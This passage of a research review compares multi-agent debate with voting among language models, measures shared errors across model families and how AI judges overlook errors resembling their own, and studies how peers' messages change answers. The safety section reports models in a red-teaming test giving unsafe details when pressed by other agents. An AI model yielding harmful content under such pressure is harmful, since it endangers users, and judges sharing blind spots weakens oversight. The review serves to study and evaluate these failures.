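Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published results of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also reported a method that combined several separate answers. The team failed to beat that method in 53 of these comparisons, although in most of the 53 its lead over the single answer was small enough to be chance. Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or cost-matched alternative, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits of multi-agent methods, so this average probably makes debate look worse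 than a random sample of studies would.

### Debate against a vote

Ferreira and colleagues ran one of the broadest matched tests, with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. They compared a three-round debate among three copies of a model with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. Debate scored higher than a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on general knowledge and 5.7 on commonsense questions. Debate made almost no difference on simple arithmetic, where the models were already right 91% of the time.

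The vote did about as well as debate. It scored 91.0% on school mathematics, against 91.2% for debate, and 76.8% on general knowledge, against 76.5%. On commonsense questions, the vote scored 80.6% and debate 78.3%, the only statistically significant difference on these tests. The two methods wrote almost the same amount of text, but debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total and took 1.6 times as long, because the agents also had to read the transcripts.

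During the debates, agents changed from wrong to right answers in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. When Ferreira and colleagues followed ten mixed teams over different numbers of rounds, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Debate tied with the vote because extra samples corrected about as many errors as the exchange did.

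The researchers also found a fault that had made debate look worse. For five models that write long chains of reasoning, the debate transcripts had filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. This left no room for a final answer, and the scoring counted the blanks as wrong. In a comparison where both methods used the same random settings, debate first trailed the vote by 1.8 points. After the researchers reran the affected debates with a larger window, the gap was 0.06 points. Other studies may have underestimated debate for the same reason.

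Biographies can't be put to a vote, so Ferreira and colleagues pooled nine separately written ones. Of the claims judges could check against a reference article, 64.6% were right in the pooled text, compared with 55.6% after debate and 54.6% in a single biography. The advantage depends on how the researchers pooled the texts, so it doesn't show that any one of the nine was better than what the debaters wrote.

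Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared debate with voting by total tokens, including those the agents read. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 MMLU-Pro questions for three rounds and were right 56.7% of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers reached about 58% with fewer tokens. The difference could easily be chance, but the results make an advantage of more than 3.5 points for debate unlikely. All five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers. A user who trusted unanimous answers would therefore have been misled far more often by the debate.

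### Copies that revise alone

A debating agent both reads other agents' answers and reconsiders its own. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the effects of the two using teams of ten copies of one model, with each copy answering three times. In the debate condition, each copy received the previous answers of its nine peers. In the self-correction condition, it received only its own. In a third condition, it received reasoning about unrelated problems. Every condition ended with a vote.

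GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains difficult questions in subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The first four numeric columns show accuracy in percent, and the last two show the average number of tokens per question.

| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revising alone | Tokens, debate | Tokens, revising alone |
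|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GSM-Hard** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| **MMLU-Hard** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
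| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in all six cases, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. It also used 2 to 3.5 times as many tokens, and most of the extra tokens were input. On GSM-Hard, Qwen generated about 2,400 tokens per question in both conditions, but it processed 15,812 input tokens per question in the debate and 3,060 when its copies worked alone.

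Qwen benefited more from seeing reasoning about a different problem than from seeing a peer's reasoning about the problem it was solving. This suggests that the content of the peers' answers contributed little. The unrelated text may have helped by showing sound arithmetic, so the result doesn't prove that any unrelated text would have the same effect.

The experiment supports self-checking less strongly than it appears to, because ten copies revised separately and then voted, so the gain over one answer combines the effects of revision and voting. On GSM-Hard, the debaters could write only 350 tokens per turn and saw at most 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, which may have left out steps they needed to check it. Ministral copies with a right answer on that test abandoned it 70% of the time after reading their peers. This collapse may not occur when agents can see complete solutions.

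Wunderlich and colleagues found that a single copy of Llama 3.1 70B did worse when it repeatedly criticised and revised its own answer than when it answered once. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's data, one agent with ten times the usual allowance for checking its work did at least as well as a full debate. A model's ability to check itself seems to vary with the model and the instructions, so a vote is a more dependable baseline than self-checking for judging peer questioning.

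### Which questions debate helps

Hu and colleagues limited each method to 960 written tokens per question. A single answer could use all 960, and three voters had 320 each. Two debaters each had three turns of 192, 128 and 64 tokens, which left 192 for a moderator's verdict.

On questions that require several facts, Llama 3.1 8B was right 39.7% of the time with one answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral 3 8B scored 48.3%, 49.0% and 47.0%, respectively. Llama's gain was largest on questions that needed three facts, where debate beat the vote by 13 percentage points. But although the methods had the same compute limit, debate used more of it. Llama wrote a median of 518 tokens per question in debates and 26 in votes. Counting the text it read as well, a debate took about 2.4 times as much compute as a vote, so the result can't show that debate beats a vote that uses the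 same amount.

As with Llama, debate helped Ministral most when the three samples had all given different answers. It changed Ministral's vote from wrong to right on 14 of these questions and from right to wrong on 9. The corresponding counts were 8 and 16 when two samples agreed, and 5 and 8 when all three agreed.

Choosing the right method for each question could matter more than choosing one method for all. If someone had known in advance which method would get each question right, Llama's accuracy would have been 57.7%, 14 points above debate alone. Debating only when all three samples differed gained just 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, and both gains could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues also asked Llama to give a reason its answer might be wrong and to say whether it would change the answer. Llama changed its answer on all 127 questions where its samples had agreed,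 including the 66 it had got right, so its replies could not be used to tell which answers needed a debate. The prompt may have encouraged this by asking only for reasons against the answer.

On school mathematics, Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% with the vote to 60.7% with debate. Short turns may explain much of this, since a debater had at most 192 tokens in which to work out a solution. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, studied this problem by giving each agent a fixed window for both reading and writing:

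room to think = window − question − (number of agents − 1) × length of a message − overhead

With a 4,000-token window, a 200-token question, 500-token messages and 100 tokens of overhead, each of five debaters has 1,700 tokens left for its own reasoning after reading the other four debaters' messages, while each of five voters has 3,700 because voters read no messages.

Nguyen and colleagues tested five open models on four sets of questions, varying the context window and the number of agents. A vote among the same number of agents matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. In a statistical test of each setting, the vote was clearly ahead in 57%, debate in 0.5%, and neither in the rest. The vote led by 42 points with a window of 1,200 tokens, partly because some debaters had almost no tokens left for reasoning. At 6,000 tokens its lead was below one point, and Qwen2.5-7B showed no clear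 difference between the two methods on school mathematics with windows up to 32,000 tokens.

Many of debate's losses in this experiment therefore happened because agents ran out of room. With enough room, debate and voting tied. Debate could still win if reading peers' responses raised the accuracy an agent can reach with unlimited room, but in the four cases where Nguyen and colleagues measured this, the effect was small, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

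### Evidence that peers add something

Wunderlich and colleagues compared methods by estimated computing time, using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. A single answer from the model was correct on 64.3% of questions. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best voting setup reached 68.7%, the best debate setup 70.0% and the best mixture of agents 71.4%. In a mixture of agents, several agents answer, the next layer of agents reads all their answers and writes improved ones, and a final agent combines the results. Here every agent was a copy of the same model.

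The vote stopped improving at around ten samples, while the mixture of agents kept improving up to the largest size tested. Peers could plausibly outperform the vote this way, because an agent that reads the alternatives can still change a model's most common answer after it has settled, when more votes can't. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend the vote for budgets of up to three times the cost of one answer.

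The size of the advantage is uncertain. Each accuracy has a margin of error of about three points either way, which is as large as the lead. The researchers also picked the best of several settings for each method using the same questions they scored it on. Debate and mixtures of agents had more chances to score well by luck, because they have two settings to vary (the number of agents and the number of rounds or layers) while the vote has only one. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tried a mixture of agents with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on questions from the same test, it scored 7.2 points below a vote that used the same number of tokens. The larger model may be better at judging which answer to keep, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

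*When Debate Helps* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, a different group from Auto-Arena's) also reports an advantage for debate. Four debating copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% over eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote among 20 answers. Without the 60 questions on moral scenarios, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Debate may suit that subject, or the model's most common answer may have often been wrong there for some other reason.

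#### Safer answers

The evidence for peers looks stronger in safety tests, where the aim is to avoid harmful answers. *RedDebate* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2025) gave three small models prompts from HarmBench, a collection designed to draw out harmful content. The models read one another's responses and revised their own over three rounds. A separate model, LlamaGuard, labelled every response as safe or unsafe. In one version, GPT-4o-mini questioned the three models, asking for evidence and pointing out hidden assumptions.

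Plain debate led to slightly fewer unsafe responses than having each model revise alone, and adding a questioner made a larger difference. The share of unsafe responses was 38.7% with single answers, 32.9% when each model revised alone, 28.8% in a plain debate and 21.0% in a debate with a questioner. The order was the same for a second trio of models, with 44.4%, 37.0%, 34.7% and 28.9%. Asad and colleagues report that using a weaker open model as the questioner also improved results, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on GPT-4o-mini's safety training.

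Self-critique, in which a model revises its own response according to safety principles written by people, came closer to matching debate. Asad and colleagues let the model keep revising until it had written about as many tokens as a debater writes in three rounds, but it still gave more unsafe responses than debate did. One model needed nine revisions to come close. The debaters' advantage probably depends on a memory of lessons from earlier debates, which the self-critiquing models lacked. Without that memory, debate with questioning produced more unsafe responses on HarmBench than self-critique did, at 21.0% against 15.4% for the first trio of models and 28.9% against 8.3% for the second. On CoSafe, a set of conversations with less direct requests, debate produced fewer unsafe responses even without memory, at 4.5% against 8.1% for the first trio and 5.8% against 11.2% for the second.

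The largest reductions came from turning past mistakes into rules that reject similar prompts before any model answers. This brought unsafe responses on HarmBench down to 3.6% and 0.2%. Debate helped find the mistakes, but the rules then worked as a filter.

Asad and colleagues compared the debate with questioning to drawing five separate answers, which used more tokens per model. On average, 42.7% of the separate answers were unsafe, compared with 28.9% in the debate. Drawing more answers isn't expected to change their average, so a better alternative would use LlamaGuard to pick a safe answer from the five whenever there is one. By the study's figures, this would leave 29.7% of prompts with an unsafe answer, almost the same as the debate.

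Questioning also made some answers less safe. Llama and Phi often began with short, cautious replies, then gave unsafe details when other agents pressed them. This is useful in a test designed to find weaknesses, but a developer who used debate to answer real users would need to check the final response.

#### Peer-reviewed medical answers

*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* reports a clear gain over voting, though the two methods did not use equal compute. Five open models answered 2,017 questions from medical exams and research papers, then scored each other's reasoning from zero to five. The system adopted the answer with the best-rated reasoning, so no model had to change its answer. The best team averaged 82.0% over the three question sets, compared with 78.9% for the best vote and 77.7% for the best single model, GPT-oss-20B.

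The gap was wider when both methods used the same models. With all five, *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* reports 81.4% accuracy for peer review and 75.4% for the vote. The vote did worse than GPT-oss-20B alone because it counted every model equally, including one that was right only 43.7% of the time. Peer review could discount the weak model's answers because it gave good reasoning higher marks. A vote that gave better models more weight might have achieved part of the same gain.

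Peer review among five models takes 30 calls (five answers and 25 reviews), while the vote takes five. The researchers didn't compare peer review with a vote among 30 answers, most of them from the strongest models. They also chose the best team after seeing the results for all 26 combinations, but peer review's lead was too consistent for this choice to explain.

### Mixed teams and same-model teams

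In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies of the same model. Some of the mixed teams' errors may have been easier to correct. A team with two weak models and one strong one can start with a wrong majority on a question that the strong model answers easily, whereas a team of copies has no stronger member to correct the others.

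The higher rate did not make debate better than voting. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote among nine answers from its models. Debate scored 88.4% and voting scored 89.4%. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it recurred with a second set of problems. Debate won 83 of 320 comparisons.

Larger mixed teams did slightly better. With five agents drawn from four models, debate and voting tied overall. In one arrangement, debate beat voting by 2.8 points on general knowledge, but this was the only significant win for debate among many comparisons, so it may be due to chance.

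Mixing models helped weaker teams. On knowledge questions, debating teams beat their own best member by at least ten points in 19 cases. They gained an average of 13.5 points in those cases, but a vote among the same models gained 16.4. The benefit seems to come from having different models answer, whether or not they debate.

The members' ability mattered more than their variety. Debating teams of three strong models averaged 93.7%, while teams of three weak models averaged 75.6%. Wunderlich and colleagues found that adding weaker models can reduce performance. A mixture of agents with three copies of Llama 3.1 70B and two of the 8B version scored 67.5%, while one with only the three 70B copies scored 70.1%.

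Giving copies of one model different personalities did not bring the benefits of using different models. When Ferreira and colleagues assigned debaters unusual reasoning styles, such as that of a Zen master who speaks in riddles, average accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.9%. Three nearly identical personalities lowered accuracy more than three very different ones, so the drop came from role-playing itself rather than from the variety of roles.

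### Why the results differ

The table lists comparisons with equal cost by at least one measure. It leaves out the medical study, where peer review cost several times as much as the vote. Figures are percentages of correct answers, except in the last row.

| Source | Models | Questions | What was equal | Alternative | With peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | 23 models, teams of copies | Four sets | Number of answers | Vote of nine: 84.8 | Debate: 84.4 |
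| Ferreira and colleagues | 80 mixed teams | Four sets | Number of answers | Vote of nine: 89.4 | Debate: 88.4 |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU-Hard | Number of answers | Revising alone, then a vote: 66.7 | Debate: 60.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Several facts | Ceiling on written tokens | Vote of three: 40.3 | Debate: 43.7 |
| Hu and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B | Several facts | Ceiling on written tokens | Vote of three: 49.0 | Debate: 47.0 |
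| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | Total tokens (vote used fewer) | Vote of 16: 58.1 | Debate: 56.7 |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | MMLU-Pro | Computing time, roughly | Best vote: 68.7 | Debate: 70.0; mixture of agents: 71.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Eight sets | Number of answers | Vote of 20: 71.6 | Debate: 74.8 |
| Asad and colleagues | Three small models | HarmBench | Tokens per model (alternative used more) | Unsafe among five separate answers: 42.7 | Unsafe in questioned debate: 28.9 |

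Much of the disagreement arises because studies compare debate with different alternatives. Debate usually beats a single answer, but it seldom beats a vote among several answers by much. Its clearest advantage in the table is over separate answers with no method of choosing among them. Choosing among answers is also a problem in free-form writing. For such tasks, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends comparing debate with a simpler arrangement in which one model reads several independent drafts and selects or combines them.

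Starting accuracy matters too, as the break-even condition for challenges predicts. Zhao and colleagues refine that condition by separating two kinds of question on which the team's first vote is wrong. On some, at least one agent has the right answer and the others outvote it. On the rest, nobody has it. Then

debate's gain over the first vote = outvoted answers recovered + new answers found − right answers spoiled

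with each term as a share of all questions. Suppose the first vote is right on 70 questions out of 100, a minority has the right answer on 15, and nobody has it on the other 15. If debate recovers six outvoted answers, finds one new one and spoils four, it gains three points. If the vote had been right on 90 questions, with five of each other kind, the same rates would cost it almost three points. Even a gain over the first vote isn't enough to justify the cost, because a larger vote might have done as well.

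Debate can recover an outvoted answer only if the agents can tell that it is better. A reader can often see that a response contains harmful instructions, or that a medical argument skips a step, without knowing the answer beforehand. A remembered fact or a commonsense judgement is much harder to check by reading someone else's reasons for it. This difference fits the results for safety, medicine and commonsense questions, but no study here varied how easy the answers were to check while keeping everything else the same. The poor results on school mathematics show that checkable answers are not enough if the agents have too little room to check them.

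Most of these experiments used models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are far weaker than the best current ones. A stronger model makes fewer errors but may be better at recognising them, so peer questioning could compare either better or worse with a single model as models improve. Asad and colleagues also ran their debates with Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Safety improved from round to round, but that doesn't show whether another method would have achieved as much for the same cost.

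Peers should have the greatest advantage when each holds evidence that the others lack, because a vote cannot combine that evidence. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi built such a task for five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, which had to choose among four candidates. All five saw clues that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of six further clues that together pointed to the right one. Debate was right 18.2% of the time. A vote among 30 answers used nearly as many tokens but was right only 1.0% of the time, because most agents with partial evidence chose the candidate that the shared clues favoured (about four in five first-round answers).

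The debaters still did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. All five agents mentioned every private clue they held in only 6% of cases. When the agents received messages about other cases instead, they scored 24.8%, which suggests that debate beat the vote more by getting agents to abandon their initial wrong answers than by sharing evidence. A single copy that saw all the clues was right 92.5% of the time and used about a thirtieth of the tokens.

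## Measurements of the errors that different models share

A second model is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first model's, but even models from competing companies share more errors than would be expected by chance. How many more depends on how chance is defined.

### Counting shared wrong answers

Two models that are usually right will agree on most questions, whether or not their errors are related. Researchers therefore take the questions that both models get wrong and compare how often the two give the same wrong answer with how often they would if their errors were unrelated.

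Suppose two models both get the same 30 four-option questions wrong, and they choose the same wrong option on 15, or 50%. If each model picked at random among the three wrong options, they would match about one time in three, or on ten questions. The five extra matches look like shared misconceptions.

But suppose that both models, when wrong, choose B 60% of the time, C 30% and D 10%, whatever the question. The chance of a match is then

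0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46

or about 14 questions out of 30. A habit of favouring certain letters explains almost the whole excess.

Models can share a preference for certain answer letters on multiple-choice questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, gave GPT-4.1 and a smaller version 48 science questions on which each letter was right equally often. Both chose D only about 15% of the time, even after Ding shuffled the options. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for certain letters, though it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

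A stricter baseline also accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the wrong answers of all the other models to estimate how tempting each option is, then add up the squares as above, separately for each question. They also adjust for difficulty, since any two models are more likely to fail together on a hard question. Among 18 models from six families, they still found significantly more shared errors than this baseline predicts.

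The stricter baseline is less useful for judging how far to trust agreement between models. If every model has the same misconception, the baseline already includes it, so it doesn't show up in the result. The method shows whether two particular models are unusually alike, but a flat baseline comes closer to measuring how often agreement will mislead a user.

### How alike different companies' models are

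*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used three collections of models' answers. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's HELM project. For the third, models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own for 450 résumé-job pairs.

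| Collection | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Flat chance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 | Not applicable (ratings) | Not applicable |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options. Every pair of models on Hugging Face, and 97.5% of pairs on HELM, agreed more often than the chance rate. On the résumés, the errors of two typical models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

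Kim and colleagues then estimated which shared traits are associated with more agreement on errors. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was 6.6 points higher for models from the same developer and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On HELM, a shared developer was associated with only 2.2 points more agreement, and on the résumés it had no clear effect.

Accuracy made a larger difference on HELM. With the developer held constant, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors an estimated 13.5 points more often than two average models. On Hugging Face, the increase was about five points. Someone who pairs the best models from two companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

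Part of the accuracy effect may be unrelated to how the models were made. A strong model rules out the implausible options and errs mainly when one wrong option is especially plausible, so two strong models would often choose the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to correct.

That explanation does not account for how similar some pairs of models were. On the questions that both got wrong, about 22% of the test, Google's Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

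Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity over all answers, right and wrong:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions. By chance, both would be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 1.3%, for a total agreement of 65.3%. If they agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that choose different answers by narrow margins count as similar.

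Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity, measured with a metric called CAPA, rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend. However, CAPA spreads chance errors evenly over the wrong options, so wrong options that tempt many models could still contribute to the trend.

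#### Confident errors in newer models

Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Each model answered every question several times, and Ding used its most common answer. To set the chance baseline, Ding shuffled the models' wrong answers among the questions, which preserves the models' preferences for certain answer letters. In the table, p is the probability of getting at least as many matches by chance.

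| Model compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong answer | Baseline rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 (67%) | 31% | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 (71%) | 38% | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 (50%) | 27% | 0.07 |

The samples are tiny, and the result for Opus is not statistically significant. A free shuffle may also set the baseline too low, because it can move an answer of D to a question where D is right. The other model got that question wrong, so it can't have answered D too. With a flat one-in-three baseline, the probabilities would be about 0.009, 0.004 and 0.18, so the evidence for Haiku and Sonnet doesn't depend on the shuffle.

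Asking either company's models again would usually have produced the same errors. On the questions that both got wrong, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer in at least 84% of its samples on average, and the Claude models in at least 70%.

#### Predicting which models fail together

In September 2026, Tieman and Markou, in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared failures from the way models write. They collected 50 replies from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the replies with file-compression software, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two replies compress much better together than apart, they have patterns in common. Where C is the compressed length and xy is the two replies joined together,

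distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

The researchers repeated the measurement with the characters of each reply scrambled, and removed the part of the distance that the scrambled text could explain. The remainder reflects how the models order their text. Similar ordering may be a sign of a common origin, such as shared training data, but it may also come from similar instructions or settings.

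Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers across ten tests. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared failure was −0.216. The correlation was negative on all ten tests but clearly different from zero on only four. On a scale with a maximum of one, shared failure above a baseline built from the other models' errors fell from 0.167 among the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.086 among the least alike. Even the least similar pairs therefore shared more errors than expected from that baseline.

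A correlation this weak is a poor guide to choosing an examiner for a particular model. The result also depends on the scrambling step, since greater uncorrected distance was slightly associated with more shared failure. Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams chosen for their distance perform better.

### Agreement as a sign of correctness

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they share errors, but it is still evidence. In the earlier example, two models are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time and on a wrong one 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time.

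If both models are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, the average rate on HELM, they agree on the right answer 72% of the time and on a wrong one 7.2% of the time. An agreed answer is then wrong about one time in 11. That is still better than one model alone, but if the models' errors were independent, an agreed answer would be wrong only one time in 49.

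The error correlation in this example is 0.5. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) measured correlations of 0.47 between models from different families, 0.52 between different models of one family, and 0.68 between repeated samples from one model. Errors were therefore less correlated between families than between repeated samples from one model, but they were still far from independent.

Liu also had four models from different companies solve problems separately. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all four agreed 85% of the time, and their shared answer was right in 99.5% of those cases. A wrong calculation can end in almost any number, so models that make mistakes rarely give the same wrong answer. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro, where models choose from a short list of answers, unanimous answers were right only 77% and 70% of the time, respectively.

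The GPQA figure rests on few questions, since the published rates imply that the models were unanimous on about 26 of 198 and wrong on six of these. The panel's accuracy on GPQA was surprisingly low, at 37%. Ding measured 63% for one of the panel's models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on questions from the same test. Some of the errors Liu reported may therefore come from how the study requested or read the models' answers.

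*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a particularly high rate of shared error. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. The paper attributes the vote's lower accuracy to shared errors, but an unweighted vote also gives the weakest models as much influence as the best.

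The pattern extends beyond multiple-choice questions to forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be a fair comparison. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

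### What an examiner overlooks

An examiner that relies only on its own knowledge will approve an error it would have made itself, unless its questions reveal a contradiction. The same is true of a panel of AI reviewers that all overlook the same weakness.

Kim and colleagues showed how shared errors distort grading by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another model answers 60 correctly. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 15, including nine where they give the same wrong answer. The judge would credit the other model with 64 correct answers, because it would accept those nine errors and reject five correct answers to questions it got wrong itself. In the study, judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer or family, and underrated more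 accurate ones.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). This bias extended beyond a judge's own family, so excluding related models would not remove it.

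Checking by a different family does help. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had open models check answers on nine tests and measured

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

The gain from checking was largest when the checker came from a different family than the solver and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or other models in their family. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from checking themselves because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

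Among the strongest recent models, using judges from different companies added little independence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. By the formula for effective opinions given earlier, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Across the six leading models tested, judges from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among three versions of Gemini.

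The leading judges shared far fewer errors with small open models (a correlation of 0.07). Adding five of these models to the six leading judges raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a vote of all eleven was right on 91.5% of pairs, while a vote of just GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3%. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the larger panel did better, with 71.3% right against 68.0%. A weaker judge may be more independent simply because it makes many errors of its own.

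### Faulty questions and the difference between answering and checking

Some shared errors may be faults in the test. In Ding's study, GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models got the same six questions wrong. On one, the official answer was B and every model chose D. The models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

Faulty answer keys could also make strong models look more alike than weak ones. Suppose the key is wrong on three of a test's 100 questions, and models give the true answer to all three. These questions make up three of the ten apparent errors of a model that scores 90%, but only three of the 40 apparent errors of one that scores 60%. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly reversing up to 10% of the labels barely changed the correlation among their small open judges, from 0.208 to 0.226. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so the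 result is weak evidence about judges that are wrong on only 8%.

Unstated conventions can also lead models to the same wrong answer. Liu found that the models were unanimously wrong on some GPQA questions because they all reported a quantity in the usual textbook unit. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automatic judge and found that the two made errors in the same cases. It lists several possible causes, including conventions that the grading instructions left out and disagreement among the human raters. Its data can't separate these from causes within the models, such as shared training.

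Most of these studies measure errors in answering, while an examiner has to recognise errors in someone else's answer. A model may be better at one than at the other. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which used four tests about the reasons behind an answer, models' own answers matched their evaluations from 46% of the time on one test to 90% on another. However, the tests also differ in how much agreement chance would produce.

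Across pairs of models, Kuai and colleagues found that the more errors a judge shared with another model when answering questions, the more readily it approved that model's wrong answers. The correlation was about 0.5 on MMLU-Pro and 0.45 on MATH-500. Shared errors in answering are therefore a useful warning, but to find out what an examiner will miss, a developer has to test it on wrong answers from the model it will examine.

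## Experiments on how a peer's message changes an answer

A language model may change its answer just because it is asked again. If an agent answers B, reads a peer's message arguing for C and then answers C, the message may have caused the change, or the agent might have switched anyway. To tell the difference, researchers have to ask the same agent again without showing it the peer's message.

### Changes that happen without a peer

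Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran this control with five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The copies first answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy then answered again under three conditions, starting from its first answer each time: without seeing its peers' responses, after seeing its four peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

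This gave 5,200 cases. In 1,923 of them (37%), the copy changed its answer without seeing any peer. Hao and colleagues count a case as conformity only if the copy kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's after seeing the peers' answers but not their reasoning. That happened in 960 of the remaining 3,277 cases (29.3%).

| When the answer changed | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
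|---|---|---|---|---|
| On reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Only after seeing peers' answers (conformity) | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
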